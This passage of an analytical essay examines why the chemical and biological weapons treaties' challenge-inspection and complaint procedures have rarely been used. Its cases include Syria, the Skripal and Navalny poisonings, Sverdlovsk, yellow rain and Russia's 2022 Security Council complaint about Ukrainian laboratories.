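These advantages are smaller than they look. Syria would have kept the record of vehicles, and could have started it a full day after learning the location. If the inspectors had found chlorine at Barzah, they would still have had to link it to the attacks. If they had found nothing, Syria's allies would have exploited that result. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, had similarly warned that a team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria and found nothing would give Russia "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts".

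Syria might also have refused to let the inspectors in. Greengarden concedes that a refusal would have harmed the whole challenge procedure, though it would at least have put Syria in open breach of the treaty.

Another danger was that Syria would demand a challenge inspection in the United States. Greengarden suggests that several countries could have jointly requested the inspection of Syria, so that none stood out as a target, and expects that the Council would have blocked a retaliatory request as frivolous. That expectation is too optimistic. Blocking a request would have taken 31 votes, a rule that would have protected Syria's request as well as the American one, and the Council had failed to agree on a response to Khan Shaykhun five months earlier.

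An air strike also serves a different purpose from an inspection. The three governments said they wanted to show that the use of chemical weapons would never become normal, and an inspection of Barzah would not have punished anyone for Douma. But an earlier strike had not stopped the attacks. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 missiles at the Shayrat air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Aircraft were taking off from the base again within hours, and the attack on Douma came a year later.

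Greengarden's case is therefore most convincing on the choice of target. A challenge inspection might have shown whether Barzah was worth destroying, and it would have delayed the United States by a week or two. There is much less reason to think it would have stopped the Syrian government from dropping chlorine.

### The attribution team and the problem of proof

After the Joint Investigative Mechanism ended, Britain led calls for the OPCW to name the perpetrators itself. In June 2018, a special session of all the members voted 82 to 24 to give the Technical Secretariat this task in Syria. The Secretariat then set up the Investigation and Identification Team. The same decision allowed the Director-General to help any other member identify the perpetrators of a chemical attack, if that member asked.

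The team did not need Syria's consent to exist, and no country could veto it. But some members said the decision amounted to rewriting the convention, and the dispute spread to the OPCW's budget, which passed that autumn by 99 votes to 27 instead of by consensus. The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian government for sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest of its weapons, and Syria let the deadline pass.

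Trapp regards improvised missions as a flexible answer to an emergency, but repeats a warning from a 2018 book to which Trapp contributed that the rules for an ad hoc mission are open to interpretation, whereas the treaty's own procedures were negotiated over years. The members have not agreed on standards of proof for such missions, the OPCW has to negotiate the procedures with the countries most involved, and its conclusions "are open to challenge". The book expresses doubt that the OPCW can rely indefinitely on such missions instead of the convention's own procedures.

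Syria and Russia, for example, objected to the report on Douma. They criticised the choice of witnesses and laboratories and said that the mission had not followed the convention's procedures. They also disputed the number of victims, called some findings mere probabilities, and denied that the evidence showed the gas cylinders had fallen from an aircraft. The Secretariat had to publish a detailed defence of its work.

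Even after a challenge inspection, Russia could have disputed the number of dead or the path of a cylinder, and the treaty's detailed rules deal more with access and timing than with how much evidence is enough. But complaints about the procedure would have been harder to sustain, because Syria and Russia had both accepted the rules when they joined the treaty. Syria also could not have bargained over the inspectors' mandate before they arrived.

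### The poisonings of Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury, and his daughter Yulia fell ill from a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Theresa May, then prime minister, demanded an explanation by the end of the following day, whereas a clarification request under Article IX would have given Russia ten days to answer. Trapp observes that Britain did not follow the article in seeking clarification.

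Britain treated the poisoning as a crime for its own police to investigate, and invited the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. Article VIII of the convention allows the Secretariat to give members this kind of help. A government requests the visit to its own territory, so it needs neither a vote nor the consent of the country it suspects. The experts confirmed which poison the attackers had used, but their mandate gave them no access to anything in Russia.

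British officials also hinted that Russia had left part of its chemical weapons programme out of its declaration. A challenge inspection could have tested that suspicion if Britain knew of a site to name, but Britain never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW. The members added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of most tightly controlled chemicals, effective June 2020, but, as Masterson notes, the OPCW never formally investigated Russia over the attack.

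Two months after that change, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight within Russia. He was later treated in Berlin, and the OPCW found a Novichok agent in samples taken from him. This time, 45 members used Article IX, sending Russia a joint clarification request in October 2021. Russia denied responsibility and replied with questions for Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The 45 governments were not satisfied, but none demanded an inspection.

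By then the OPCW's members had several substitutes to choose from, each with a different source of authority.

| Substitute | Where its mandate comes from | Why it was easier to start |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission | The Director-General's general authority and Syria's consent, with later endorsement by the Executive Council | No member had to make a formal accusation |
| Declaration Assessment Team | The same | It asked about Syria's own declaration |
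| Inspections at Barzah | A decision of the Executive Council | One decision covered repeated visits |
| Investigation and Identification Team | A majority vote of the members | Neither Syria nor Russia could veto it |
| Technical assistance visit | Article VIII and an invitation from the country visited | The host invites experts to its own territory |

### Russia and Ukraine accuse each other

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, each country has accused the other of using chemical weapons. Ukraine mainly accuses Russia of using CS, a common tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use it against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a weapon, for example to drive soldiers out of a trench. By November 2026 Ukraine had recorded more than 14,000 such cases, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

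The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that CS tear gas had been used in Ukraine, as Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) recounts. Ukraine then investigated one attack in detail with the OPCW's help and concluded that Russian troops had used CS against its positions near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024. The OPCW's Secretariat published the results in November 2026 at Ukraine's request, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*.

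Under this new arrangement, Ukraine names the culprit and the OPCW assesses how Ukraine handled the evidence. The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling met its standards, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel on the messaging service Telegram. The OPCW's approval makes tampering less likely, but the verdict still comes from one side in the war. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026).

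Russia has also accused Ukraine of using chemical weapons. In July 2026 it told the Executive Council that Ukrainian forces had used munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026) reports that Russia had sent the OPCW about 40 diplomatic notes on alleged Ukrainian use in three years.

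Russia has also asked for a technical assistance visit by OPCW experts to examine its evidence. The two sides were still discussing the request on 25 November 2026, according to Sputnik. Tarabrin hoped the visit would take place in 2027 and blamed the delay on people in the organisation who did not want to damage Ukraine's image as the innocent party.

Each government has invited experts to examine evidence it holds, but neither has demanded to see a site under the other's control. Russia could make such a demand without a seat on the Executive Council, which it failed to win for the fourth time in a row in November 2026, UNN reported. Ukraine could also use the treaty's procedure for victims, which no vote can stop.

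A challenge inspection might achieve little in a tear gas case. A Russian depot full of CS grenades could be a legal police store, and the violation is using them at the front. An inspection would be better suited to investigating undeclared production of chloropicrin munitions, if either side could identify a site to inspect.

### Sudan

The United States accused Sudan much as it had accused Iran, but this time it also imposed sanctions. When Washington imposed further measures in July 2026, Sudan's foreign ministry called them unlawful. It accused the United States of disregarding the convention's procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Rejects US Sanctions, Denies Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Those procedures include challenge inspections, so Washington could have answered the complaint by requesting one, which it had not done.

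Sudan became more conciliatory within days. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that the government said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW in checking the American allegations, and that its national committee had never been meant to replace the convention's own mechanisms. Sudan could act on this offer by asking the Executive Council to help clear up doubts about its compliance, as Article IX allows, or by inviting experts under Article VIII, as Britain did.

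Either course would leave Sudan with considerable influence over what the visitors saw. The OPCW has dealt gently with the country before. In 2019, Trapp listed Sudan as a case in which the Director-General responded diplomatically to public reports of chemical weapons use. In late November 2026 the OPCW was again offering help.

Sudan sits on the Executive Council, which is examining the allegations against it. On 24 November 2026, member states approved a new group of African countries for the Council that does not include Sudan, but their term begins only in May 2027, according to allAfrica. If another member state demanded a challenge inspection of Sudan before then, Sudan would keep its seat but could not vote on whether the inspection should go ahead.

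## Why did the biological weapons complaint route lie unused until 2022?

Any complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention depends on the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, the member Western governments most suspected of cheating, could veto an investigation. The United States built two cases against Moscow in the early 1980s and pursued both outside the Council. Later attempts to resolve suspicions through private talks, a formal consultation and a new inspection treaty also failed.

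### What Articles V and VI say

A complaint under Article VI must come from a member that "finds" another member in breach. It should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Security Council consider it. The Council then decides whether to investigate. If it does, it must tell the treaty's members the results.

A biological weapons complaint is meant for a member that has already concluded that another is cheating, and that member has to produce its evidence before anyone looks inside the suspect laboratory. A request for a chemical challenge inspection can rest on a concern.

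The article sets no deadline or standard of proof, and it doesn't specify which buildings investigators could enter or whether they could take samples. A UN disarmament official told the Council in October 2022 that the members had never filled these gaps. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, written shortly afterwards, concludes that somebody would have to draw up a mandate and procedures before any investigation could start. A guilty government could use that time to clean its laboratory.

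Article V, on consultation, is just as limited. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces it to a 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed. The negotiators borrowed some of that treaty's wording on consultation but left out the passage that let members check on each other.

Between 1980 and 1991 the treaty's members added a procedure for a formal consultative meeting. A member sends its request to Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, the three depositaries that handle the treaty's formal paperwork. The depositaries must hold a planning meeting within 30 days of the request and the formal meeting within 60, according to CBRNe World's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). But the meeting can reach a finding only by consensus, so both the accuser and the accused have to agree. Jozef Goldblat, a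 specialist in arms control law, foresaw the difficulty in 1972, when he called direct consultation "redundant" between friendly countries and "inoperative" between countries at war.

### How the veto protects a suspect

An investigation needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. In 1980, the Soviet Union could have blocked an investigation of itself even if the other 14 members had voted for it. The permanent members kept their veto over these investigations despite a suggestion during the treaty negotiations that they give it up.

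The UN Charter offers only a limited way round the problem. When the Council deals with the peaceful settlement of a dispute, a member that is a party to it must abstain. However, the Council has hardly applied this rule since 1960, and members can avoid it by denying that there is a dispute or that they are a party to it. Even if a suspect did abstain, its allies could still use their vetoes.

The veto also does not apply to procedural decisions, and The Trench argues that the 2022 vote on investigating Russia's complaint was procedural, citing the Council president's announcement that the proposal had "failed to obtain the required number of votes". This is weak evidence, because the proposal received only two votes in favour and would have failed whether or not the veto applied. There is also a precedent against this reading. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a proposal to treat an inquiry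 into the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia as procedural, and then vetoed the inquiry itself.

When the permanent members of the Security Council agree, they hardly need Article VI. Goldblat pointed out that any UN member can already bring a threat to peace before the Council. In 1991, the Council sent inspectors to look for Iraq's biological weapons as part of the Gulf War ceasefire, without needing a complaint under the treaty.

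### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, an American report from March 1980, blamed an accident at a military laboratory in the city. It judged that the laboratory had held more of the bacteria than any peaceful purpose could explain, and that the Soviet Union very probably still had an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but did not think the evidence proved current production.

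The United States raised the matter privately with Moscow on 17 March, during the treaty's first review conference in Geneva. The US Embassy in Moscow's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) records the reply a Soviet official gave three days later. The official said that people had fallen ill after eating meat from infected cattle, sold in breach of veterinary rules, and that this had "no relationship" to the convention. If the outbreak was a domestic health problem, Moscow did not have to consult anyone about it under Article V.

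That October Edmund Muskie, the US secretary of state, proposed talks between technical experts and hinted at "possible multilateral action". According to *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, the Soviet ambassador answered that the two governments had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and that he saw no use in going on. Muskie had also warned that the affair could affect the ratification of SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which the Carter administration badly wanted.

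President Reagan's officials considered the complaint procedure a year later. *CBW SIG Issues* (1981), a secret memo for senior officials from several agencies, counts six American approaches to Moscow about the outbreak. It recommends criticising the Soviet Union at the UN General Assembly and supporting a meeting of the treaty's members before considering the two remaining remedies, which were to leave the treaty or go to the Security Council, "an effort the Soviets will certainly veto".

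A complaint could have had some value even if the Soviet Union vetoed an investigation, because it would have had to do so in public. But the United States would have had to show its evidence, much of it from secret sources, and independent experts might not have found it convincing. As late as 1988, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson considered the Soviet explanation that infected meat was to blame plausible.

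Meselson later led the team that disproved the Soviet explanation. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, shows that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. The Americans had been right about the source. The researchers could establish this only because they could work in the city after the Soviet Union collapsed, and an investigation in 1980 would have needed the same access.

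### The yellow rain charges

From 1975, refugees from Laos reported that aircraft were spraying their villages with a yellow liquid that made them vomit blood. Many of the refugees were Hmong, a people who had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. By the end of 1981, the reports described 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan, where the Soviet Union or its allies were also fighting rebels.

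The Carter administration sought a UN investigation through the General Assembly because it expected a Soviet veto in the Security Council, according to a briefing for Congress by Bowman (1982). No country has a veto in the Assembly, which approved an investigation in December 1980 by 78 votes to 17, with 36 abstentions.

The Assembly could appoint experts but could not compel any government to admit them. Laos and Afghanistan refused, and the experts did not think that Cambodian officials could guarantee their safety in a civil war. As Bowman notes, all three countries had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, so they would have had a treaty duty to cooperate if the Security Council had ordered the investigation. The United States avoided a veto by going to the Assembly instead, but it could not then rely on that duty.

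The UN experts had to rely mainly on refugees. In December 1982 they reported that they "could not state that these allegations had been proven" but could not ignore the circumstantial evidence. The United States complained about their standard of evidence and let the investigation lapse. It then backed a plan for the UN Secretary-General to keep a list of experts and laboratories ready for future cases.

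By then the United States had already accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with mycotoxins, which are poisons that moulds produce. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, made the accusation in September 1981. American laboratories had found mycotoxins in a few samples from the region. The treaty covers toxins, so Haig was alleging a serious violation.

The scientific case soon weakened. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, recounts that in January 1982 a British government scientist found under a microscope that samples were mostly pollen. Meselson and other researchers then found that the yellow spots were almost identical to the droppings of Asian honeybees. In Thailand they watched swarms of bees, flying almost too high to see, shower an acre or more with yellow spots. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 samples and found none of the poisons. British scientists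 found none in about 70 more, even where an American laboratory had reported them in another part of the same sample.

The interviews were also weak evidence. Hmong military leaders had chosen which refugees the American officials met, and the officials asked leading questions. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin examined the records of 217 interviews and found that only 8% of the people interviewed had reported bloody vomiting.

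Supporters of the charge replied that the poisons could have broken down during months of storage. They also asked why bees would defecate only on villages that were resisting Communist governments. Washington had not withdrawn the accusation by 2001, and Tucker thought that soldiers might have used some other chemical. But the evidence for mycotoxins was much weaker than it had seemed to Bowman, who still called the case for chemical and toxin weapons "very strong" in a September 1983 briefing.

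Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended the decision to speak out, arguing that intelligence can rarely meet courtroom standards and that waiting for scientific proof would have endangered thousands of people. Meselson and colleagues answered that the government had treated a hypothesis as a conclusion. Tucker proposes matching the standard of proof to the purpose. The balance of the evidence could justify a public expression of concern or a request for an inspection, while sanctions would need something close to the proof required in a criminal trial. Article VI gives no guidance on which standard to apply.

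The United States continued to make its accusations outside the complaint procedure. In *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet for the public, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that the Soviet germ weapons programme and the supply of toxins both violated the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, American officials presented Sverdlovsk and yellow rain as a single case. This linked the Sverdlovsk accusation, which proved correct, to the yellow rain accusation, which most outside scientists came to doubt.

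### The private approach to Moscow

Much better evidence of a Soviet programme arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed germ weapons. Britain and the United States now had a witness from inside the programme but still didn't complain to the Security Council.

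In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors raised the Soviet biological weapons programme privately with Mikhail Gorbachev's government instead of using the complaint procedure. The two countries were negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification and large cuts in weapons, and a public quarrel could have strengthened his opponents at home. In January 1991 the Soviet Union let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes. The visitors saw equipment that looked designed for weapons work, including a chamber for testing aerosols with explosives, but their hosts denied any such work.

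The denials ended after the Soviet Union broke up. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, banned work on biological weapons. The newspaper Izvestiya responded with the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", which is listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. Yeltsin also admitted that the military was to blame for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had been the top Communist official in the region in 1979 and had taken part in the cover-up, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

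In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed what became known as the trilateral agreement. It allowed visits to any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, and visitors could take samples and interview staff. Russia could then make comparable visits in the other two countries. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments agreed on rules.

Russia and the Western governments never reached an agreement. Western teams visited Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Russia treated the inspections as a bargain between equals and raised suspicions about American activities, while the Western governments mainly wanted to know whether the Soviet programme had really ended. Talks about the military sites petered out around 1996, and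 the main Russian military laboratories, including the one at Sverdlovsk, stayed closed to Western inspectors.

The private approach got foreigners into Soviet institutes, which a vetoed complaint could not have done. But it depended on Russian goodwill, and the treaty's other members had no part in judging one of the largest violations in its history. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme.

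### Cuba's charge against the United States

In 1997 Cuba became the first state to use a formal consultative meeting. On 21 October 1996 an American aircraft used for spraying drug crops had flown over Cuba, with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. A Cuban airline crew saw it release a cloud. Two months later Cuba discovered an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that attacks potatoes, beans and other crops, and suspected that the aircraft had dropped the insects.

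Cuba asked the United States for an explanation on 26 December. The Americans replied in February that the pilot had released smoke so that the Cuban airliner would see the aircraft. Cuba was not satisfied and wrote to the UN Secretary-General. In May the State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". At the end of June Cuba asked Russia, as a depositary, to convene a formal consultative meeting.

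The members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August under a British chair. Cuba and the United States had a limited time to present their arguments on the first day. Several delegations said they could not judge the science that quickly, so the members allowed another month for written comments, and 12 governments sent them. On 15 December the chair reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

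More time might not have changed the result. Zanders points out that even excellent scientific advice could not have produced a finding that both Cuba and the United States would accept. Cuba had asked for an investigation, but the United States opposed it, saying it had already answered the charge. Zanders also notes that Cuba could have sought an inquiry by the Secretary-General, and the United States could have asked for independent DNA tests to trace where the insects came from, but neither did.

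Cuba did not then take its complaint to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The Trench suggests letting a large majority decide future consultations, but concedes that such a vote would record governments' opinions and could not establish the facts.

### The inspection protocol that failed

The treaty had no inspectorate when its members met to discuss Cuba's charge, but they were already negotiating one. From 1995 to 2001 they worked in Geneva on a protocol, an additional treaty that would have set up an international organisation with its own inspectors. In his letter on the charge, the British chair urged members to finish the protocol as soon as possible.

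Under the protocol, governments would have declared their most relevant sites each year, such as laboratories that worked on defences against germ weapons, and inspectors would have visited some of them at random. A member that suspected a violation could also have asked inspectors to investigate a site, or the area of a suspected attack or an unusual outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk. The negotiators disagreed deeply. In their working draft, the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention*, they put brackets around unsettled wording, including even the heading "Definitions".

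Governments argued at length over who could stop an investigation. Some wanted investigations to go ahead unless the new organisation's council voted to block them, as in the chemical treaty. The United States and its drug industry wanted investigations of laboratories and factories to go ahead only if the council voted to approve them. They argued that this would protect companies from malicious requests, but it would also have let a suspected country avoid investigation if it had enough allies on the council. The chair's compromise text of March 2001 required a majority of the votes cast to approve an investigation of a site, made suspected attacks easier to investigate, and gave no single country a veto.

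Drug companies were particularly worried about the random visits. A company may spend years developing a microbe that makes a drug efficiently, and a competitor that obtained a few living cells could grow its own supply. Firms also feared that customers would hear of inspectors looking for germ weapons and assume something was wrong. The American industry was more willing to accept investigations based on suspicion, provided treaty members had to approve them first and companies could protect their secrets.

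On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and said further changes could not fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that inspections would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets without catching cheats, because a weapons laboratory can look like an ordinary one. Six weeks later, journalists revealed that the United States had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ production plant made from commercially available parts. The government said both projects were defensive and legal, but inspectors might still have asked difficult questions about them.

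The other members did not go ahead without the United States. That November John Bolton, a senior State Department official, told them in Geneva that the United States believed Iraq and North Korea had germ weapons programmes, and suspected that Iran and Libya did too. All four belonged to the treaty and none had a veto in the Security Council, though a permanent member might have protected some of them. The United States did not lodge a complaint against any of the four.

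## What happened when Russia filed a complaint in 2022?

On 24 October 2022, Russia filed a complaint under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the UN Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China supported the proposal when the Council voted on 2 November. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained.

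### The charges about Ukrainian laboratories

The American money in Ukraine came from a programme that the United States began in 1991 to keep Soviet weapons, and the expertise behind them, away from criminals and other governments. In August 2005 the US Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry agreed to work together to secure dangerous germs. Russia had once benefited from the programme, but by the end of the 2000s it saw such work in neighbouring countries as a threat. Zanders dates Russia's first accusations to about 2008, when they were directed at Georgia, and finds them directed at Ukraine by 2013.

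On 6 March 2022, ten days after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that its forces had found signs of an "emergency clean-up" of a military biological programme paid for by the Pentagon. It raised the allegation in the Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. At the May meeting, its ambassador cited the supposed danger from Ukraine's laboratories to justify the invasion.

Russia seems not to have consulted the United States directly until 13 June, when it sent a list of questions and asked for a reply within ten days. The Americans answered on the tenth day that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". They asked for legible copies and promised a full answer within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting of the treaty's members, the first since Cuba's in 1997.

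Russia made four main points at that meeting, according to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter in an arms control yearbook. It cited an American patent for an invention that it said could serve biological warfare. It said Ukrainian laboratories kept collections of germs that had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine. It pointed to a Turkish-made drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. And it argued that the funding from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency itself violated the treaty.

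### The Ukrainian, American and British answers

Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did public health work. The Americans added that much of their help was the kind of peaceful cooperation that Article X of the convention encourages. Many of the documents Russia presented as secret had been on public websites for years, including that of the US embassy in Kyiv. Ukrainian scientists did destroy germs after the invasion, on the advice of the World Health Organization, in case shelling or untrained soldiers released them.

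Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, later pointed out that Russia had taken part in this kind of cooperation for nearly two decades (Quinn 2022, *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States*). Britain gave the members its own technical analysis of the Russian evidence. Its ambassador told the Security Council that the charges had "no credible basis in fact" (Woodward 2022, *Russia’s allegations have no credible basis in fact*).

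The UN's disarmament office said repeatedly that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but admitted that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia replied that the office was relying on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them. Russia was right, but this did not strengthen its evidence. A laboratory that studies dangerous diseases has to keep the germs that cause them, and the convention allows this.

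The consultative meeting opened briefly on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September. Lentzos sorts the 90 states present by what they said in public. Russia alone alleged a violation. Eight others, including China and Iran, defended its right to ask or said the United States and Ukraine should answer the questions it had raised. Another 42 rejected the charges, 12 supported the consultation without taking sides, and 25 published no view. The remaining two were the accused countries. The meeting made no finding because the states did not reach consensus.

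Zanders reports that the Russian delegation kept raising new issues while the Americans and Ukrainians answered the ones they already knew about. On the first day of the September session, Russian delegates were already seeking co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with wanting answers.

### The complaint and the vote

Russia sent its complaint as a letter to the Council's president, with a file of about 310 pages. According to Lentzos, the evidence was the same as in September. Russia also attached a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members, so Russia and the United States would have sat on it but Ukraine would not. The commission was to report with recommendations by 30 November, in time for discussion at the treaty's review conference, which opened on 28 November.

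The draft did not name a chair for the commission or explain how it would work. The only hint that anyone might visit a laboratory came when the Russian ambassador, presenting the draft, spoke of "dispatching" the commission. A visit would have been problematic because Russian troops had occupied some of the sites for months, and nobody could have shown that the evidence there was untouched.

Russia held two rounds of talks on the draft, on 26 and 31 October. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing from an organisation that follows the Council's work, says some members wanted the text to specify the commission's mandate, structure and methods, because later investigations would probably follow the first one's example. Russia put the draft to a vote without changing it.

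Just before the vote, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, set out its grievances in a speech (*Explanation of vote by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy*). He said Western governments were "simply afraid" of an investigation, particularly one in which all 15 members took part and the West could not decide alone. He said they treated their own accusations against Russia as proven without evidence but dismissed Russia's documented accusations as propaganda.

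The draft received two of the nine votes it needed. The elected members had agreed beforehand to abstain together, so it could have won at most five votes, those of the permanent members. As Security Council Report explains, a permanent member's vote against a proposal that lacks nine supporters does not count as a veto. The three Western votes against the draft therefore did not decide the result.

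### Why the elected members abstained

Mexico gave two main reasons. Its ambassador said that Article VI requires an accuser to supply evidence before an investigation can begin, and that Russia had not done so in the debate or in the talks on the draft. He also thought it unrealistic for a new commission to organise itself and report within 28 days. He suggested that the review conference consider Russia's concerns instead.

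The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022), a summary of the 42-minute meeting, gives the other explanations. Norway had reviewed the Russian file and found mostly Russia's own assertions and conclusions. It also objected that Russia had "taken the pen" and written the resolution on its own complaint. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning enough evidence at first sight to justify an inquiry. The United Arab Emirates said the Council should agree on what triggers an investigation and how it would work before setting a precedent. India preferred consultation and called for a new protocol on verification.

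Lentzos seems to overcount in concluding that 13 of the 15 members found the evidence lacking. India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates did not give weak evidence as their reason, and Gabon, which had called for an independent inquiry the week before, did not explain its vote. Some members rejected Russia's accusation, while others mainly disliked the investigation Russia proposed.

China voted in favour, saying that Russia's questions deserved an answer, but it did not endorse the charges. The Trench suggests that China voted this way because a commission made up of the Council's members would have set a precedent giving it, as a permanent member, a seat on every later investigation, including any of China itself.

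### Should Russia and the United States have abstained?

Russia had filed the complaint and the United States was one of the two countries it accused, yet both voted in the Security Council. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from voting on substantive decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. This rule does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force.

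There is a good case that the abstention rule applied, because Chapter VI expressly empowers the Council to investigate disputes and the Russian draft did not invoke Chapter VII. The main counterargument is that the vote was procedural, and the rule does not cover procedural votes. Diplomats from several elected members later told Zanders that they considered the vote procedural, but at least one permanent member's lawyers thought it was substantive.

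The answer made no difference in 2022, because without the Russian and American votes the proposal would still have failed, with one vote in favour and two against. In a closer case, though, the rule could decide whether there is an inquiry. Suppose a treaty member accuses China of preparing plague bacteria for use as a weapon, and 11 Council members want an inquiry. China could block it alone if allowed to vote, but if China had to abstain, the inquiry would go ahead unless another permanent member voted against it.

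The rule that parties to a dispute must abstain is hard to enforce. In 1971 the International Court of Justice said that the Security Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. Permanent members could claim a veto over that decision too, and the Council has never put such a question to a formal vote. Countries that abstained under the rule chose to do so. Argentina, for example, abstained in 1960 when the Council criticised Israel for abducting the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. When Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, only Norway said that Russia should have abstained, and it said so after the vote.

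The rule is still part of the Charter, and governments continue to cite it. In November 2022, the United States could have abstained without any risk of the draft passing, and challenged Russia to do the same. That would have helped anyone who later brought a complaint against Russia or China, but it would also have given other countries a precedent to use against the United States. Even if every member obeyed the rule, it would help only with opening an investigation. If the investigators found a violation and the Council then considered sanctions under Chapter VII, the guilty country could veto them.

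### An accuser with little to lose

The strength of the evidence does not explain which states used the complaint procedure. Russia filed a complaint in 2022 even though its evidence had just failed to persuade most of the governments that commented on it. Britain and the United States had a defector from inside the Soviet weapons programme in 1989, but they chose private talks over a complaint.

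A better explanation is that Russia had little to lose. By October 2022 it had been waging a war of aggression for eight months, and a failed accusation could do little further damage to its reputation. Its veto also protected it if another state responded with its own complaint. Russia also had an audience at home, where a parliamentary commission on the Ukrainian laboratories had begun meeting in March 2022. The commission delivered its report in April 2023, five months after the Council's vote.

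An unnamed diplomat told Zanders privately that Russia had no interest in answers and mainly wanted to justify the war and put Ukraine and the United States on the defensive. This is an opinion about motives, but Russia's conduct fits it, from the early search for co-sponsors to the four-week deadline. A government with such aims can find a complaint worthwhile even if the Council rejects it, but a government that wants to convince other countries has more reason to hesitate. One case cannot establish a general rule, but it does show that a state may file a complaint without expecting to win.

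The vote also supports a more favourable view of the procedure, that it filters out weak claims. Ten elected members with very different relations with Russia all declined to back its complaint, and several of them described the evidence they would want to see. Those descriptions gave later accusers some guidance on the standard of proof, which the treaty does not specify. Woodward told the Council that Britain still valued Article VI as a way to address "real, valid concerns".

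This explanation of what happened to Russia's complaint is convincing. It is much less informative about what would happen to a well-founded complaint, which the three Western permanent members could have vetoed if it had been directed at one of them. The procedure is useful as a filter only if well-founded complaints can pass through it, and nobody has yet tested it with one.

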